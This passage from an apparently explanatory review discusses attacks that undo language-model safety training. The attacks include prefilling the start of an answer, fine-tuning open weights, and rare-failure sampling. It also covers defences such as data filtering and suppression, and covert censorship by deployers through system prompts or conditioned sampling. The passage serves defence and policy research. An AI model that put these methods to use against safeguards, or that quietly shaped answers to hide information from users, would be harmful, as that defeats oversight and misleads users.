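Most of the protection remains when the attacker's proposal is only moderately good, but a very good proposal removes nearly all of it. In PosteriorBench, steering made mentions of goblins about 180 times as common, but that model had not been trained to avoid them. A similar increase may be harder to achieve for failures that developers have trained against.

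The attacker also needs a proposal. Building one by collecting the model's own failures still involves the full 10,000-fold increase in work, but an attacker who already has a proposal, such as one leaked from the developer, avoids that increase.

If an attacker can control the start of an answer, the protection also depends on which part of the answer the training changed. Suppose the toy model now ends badly only after b, with a total probability of one in a million. Training could have cut the probability of b to two in a million and left half of its endings bad. Or it could have left the probability of b at 0.1 and cut the share of bad endings after b to one in 100,000.

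An attacker who can only repeat the question needs a million draws, whether training only made the first token b rare or changed what follows it. An attacker who can write b as the first token needs two draws in the first case and 100,000 in the second. A developer can check for the weakness in the first case by measuring the failure rate from partly written answers as well as from ordinary prompts.

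An attacker who has a model's weights can reverse its safety training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistant safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often sooner. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that if a developer releases the weights of both a base model and its safety-tuned version, stronger safety tuning can increase the potential for harm.

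### Removing dangerous knowledge

Sampling methods can only use what the model has learned. Suppose a dangerous procedure depends on a number, and the model assigns probability 1/1,000 to each of 1,000 values, including the correct one. A sampler can favour the correct value only if the potential scores it above the others, and an attacker who doesn't know the value usually has no such potential. With an exact automatic check, the sampler could find the value by trial and error, as it does when it writes code that passes tests.

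O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without texts related to these threats. A keyword search flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A more selective version used a classifier to recover harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

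The researchers tested the models with harmless public questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They left out questions a model could answer correctly from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions but showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

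Circuit breaking stopped a model from using dangerous facts that someone put in the prompt, but filtering did not. The two defences together covered more attacks than either alone, though no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up the facts probably gains little from the model. But a capable model could still help a novice understand and apply them.

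Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether developers can go further by training a model to be bad at a subject. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field and removed the fifth of the training data most related to medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed texts. They then measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to fine-tune the model on before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

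| Model size (parameters) | Filtering only | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 |

The benefit of suppression grew with model size, but suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. The resistance is still modest in absolute terms, since two million tokens of fine-tuning is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens the largest model trained on.

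Glarou and Jaggi undid filtering alone with 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found that it resisted up to 305 million. Differences in subject and model size may explain part of this apparent disagreement, but the tests also measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles, which can improve as it picks up their vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. The results therefore do not show that 100,000 tokens would restore dangerous expertise.

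Filtering can protect only against harm that depends on special knowledge. A model needs no such knowledge to insult someone, flatter a user or encourage self-harm. To prevent these harms, an open model has to rely on safety training, which an attacker can reverse.

### How much risk these methods add

Sequential Monte Carlo and controlled decoding may add little to what attackers can already do. Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it instead, which is often cheaper for an attacker who wants many harmful answers. But many sampling methods need no training, so an attacker can change the target without preparing a new model.

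An attacker who has only text access to a closed model cannot use most of these methods. They can still sample repeatedly and search over prompts, but both were possible before researchers adapted sequential Monte Carlo to language models. The provider also has filters and logs that the attacker cannot inspect.

The methods therefore add most where a provider keeps the weights private, so users cannot freely fine-tune the model, but lets them control token choices or the start of an answer. The largest developers have mostly removed this control from their newest models. Older models and smaller services may still offer it, and a provider that restored it for customers' convenience would expose its models to these methods again.

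Defenders benefit from the same methods. The developer of a closed model has full access before release, so it can use importance sampling and trained proposals to look for failures, whereas attackers are limited to text. It can then retrain the model or add a filter. This advantage is only partial, since an attacker needs just one important kind of failure that the evaluator missed. It is weaker still for open models, because attackers get the same access as defenders on the day of release and nobody can recall downloaded copies.

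Restrictions on sampling also affect independent testers, who need token probabilities to estimate the rates of rare failures efficiently. A tester who sees only text needs about three million answers without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. Testing a single question this way on GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $15,000 at 500 tokens per answer.

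Providers could reduce this problem by giving vetted testers the access they have withdrawn from the public. OpenAI already restricts some specialised models for biology and cybersecurity to approved organisations. Anthropic lets researchers apply to keep using models it has retired. Similar programmes could give testers token probabilities and control over the start of an answer.

### Censorship by the deployer

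People who deploy a model can misuse these controls too. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods are "purpose-agnostic tools" and that whoever defines the desired behaviour decides whether the tools protect people or censor them. They focus on governments and the companies that train large models. They count use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users.

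They use "inference-time control" to mean system prompts and output classifiers, not controlled decoding. They consider these the easiest tools to misuse because a deployer can change them quickly, without retraining the model or having much expertise. In one of their examples, journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal. In another, the answers of Elon Musk's model Grok shifted towards his political views, apparently after changes to its system prompt.

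Governments can also influence training. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

Posterior sampling could make censorship harder to notice than a refusal does. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to some question mention a particular event, and a deployer conditions the model on not mentioning it. The posterior is log(1/0.95) = 0.05 nats from the original model, and the remaining answers keep their relative probabilities. A reader would see fluent, ordinary answers and no sign that anything was missing. A tester who knew the original rate was 5% could detect the change with 59 answers, because the original model would have less than a 5% chance of never mentioning the event in that many. But without access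 to the original model, a tester would not know what rate to expect.

Filtering training data can have a more lasting effect. Ball and Hackemann note that a model cannot produce information missing from its training data unless later training or the prompt supplies it. Filtering can therefore help keep dangerous knowledge out of open models, but it would also make it hard for users to recover information about a censored historical event. Studies they cite found that Western models also censor some answers in Simplified Chinese, apparently because government censorship has shaped the text available for training.

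Ball and Hackemann discuss several objections. A government can censor AI without these methods by banning foreign models, as China has done. Democracies have courts and laws that limit abuse, although these protect less well against private companies, and in the United States the First Amendment may even protect a company that biases its own model. Some people also see jailbreaks as a safeguard for freedom, like the VPNs used to get around internet censorship.

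If jailbreaks have that value, closing off every way to influence sampling hurts users as well as attackers. Ball and Hackemann think alignment research should continue, because unaligned models can cause serious harm. They call for competition between models, more openness about how companies align them, and tests for censorship that do not depend on the provider's cooperation.
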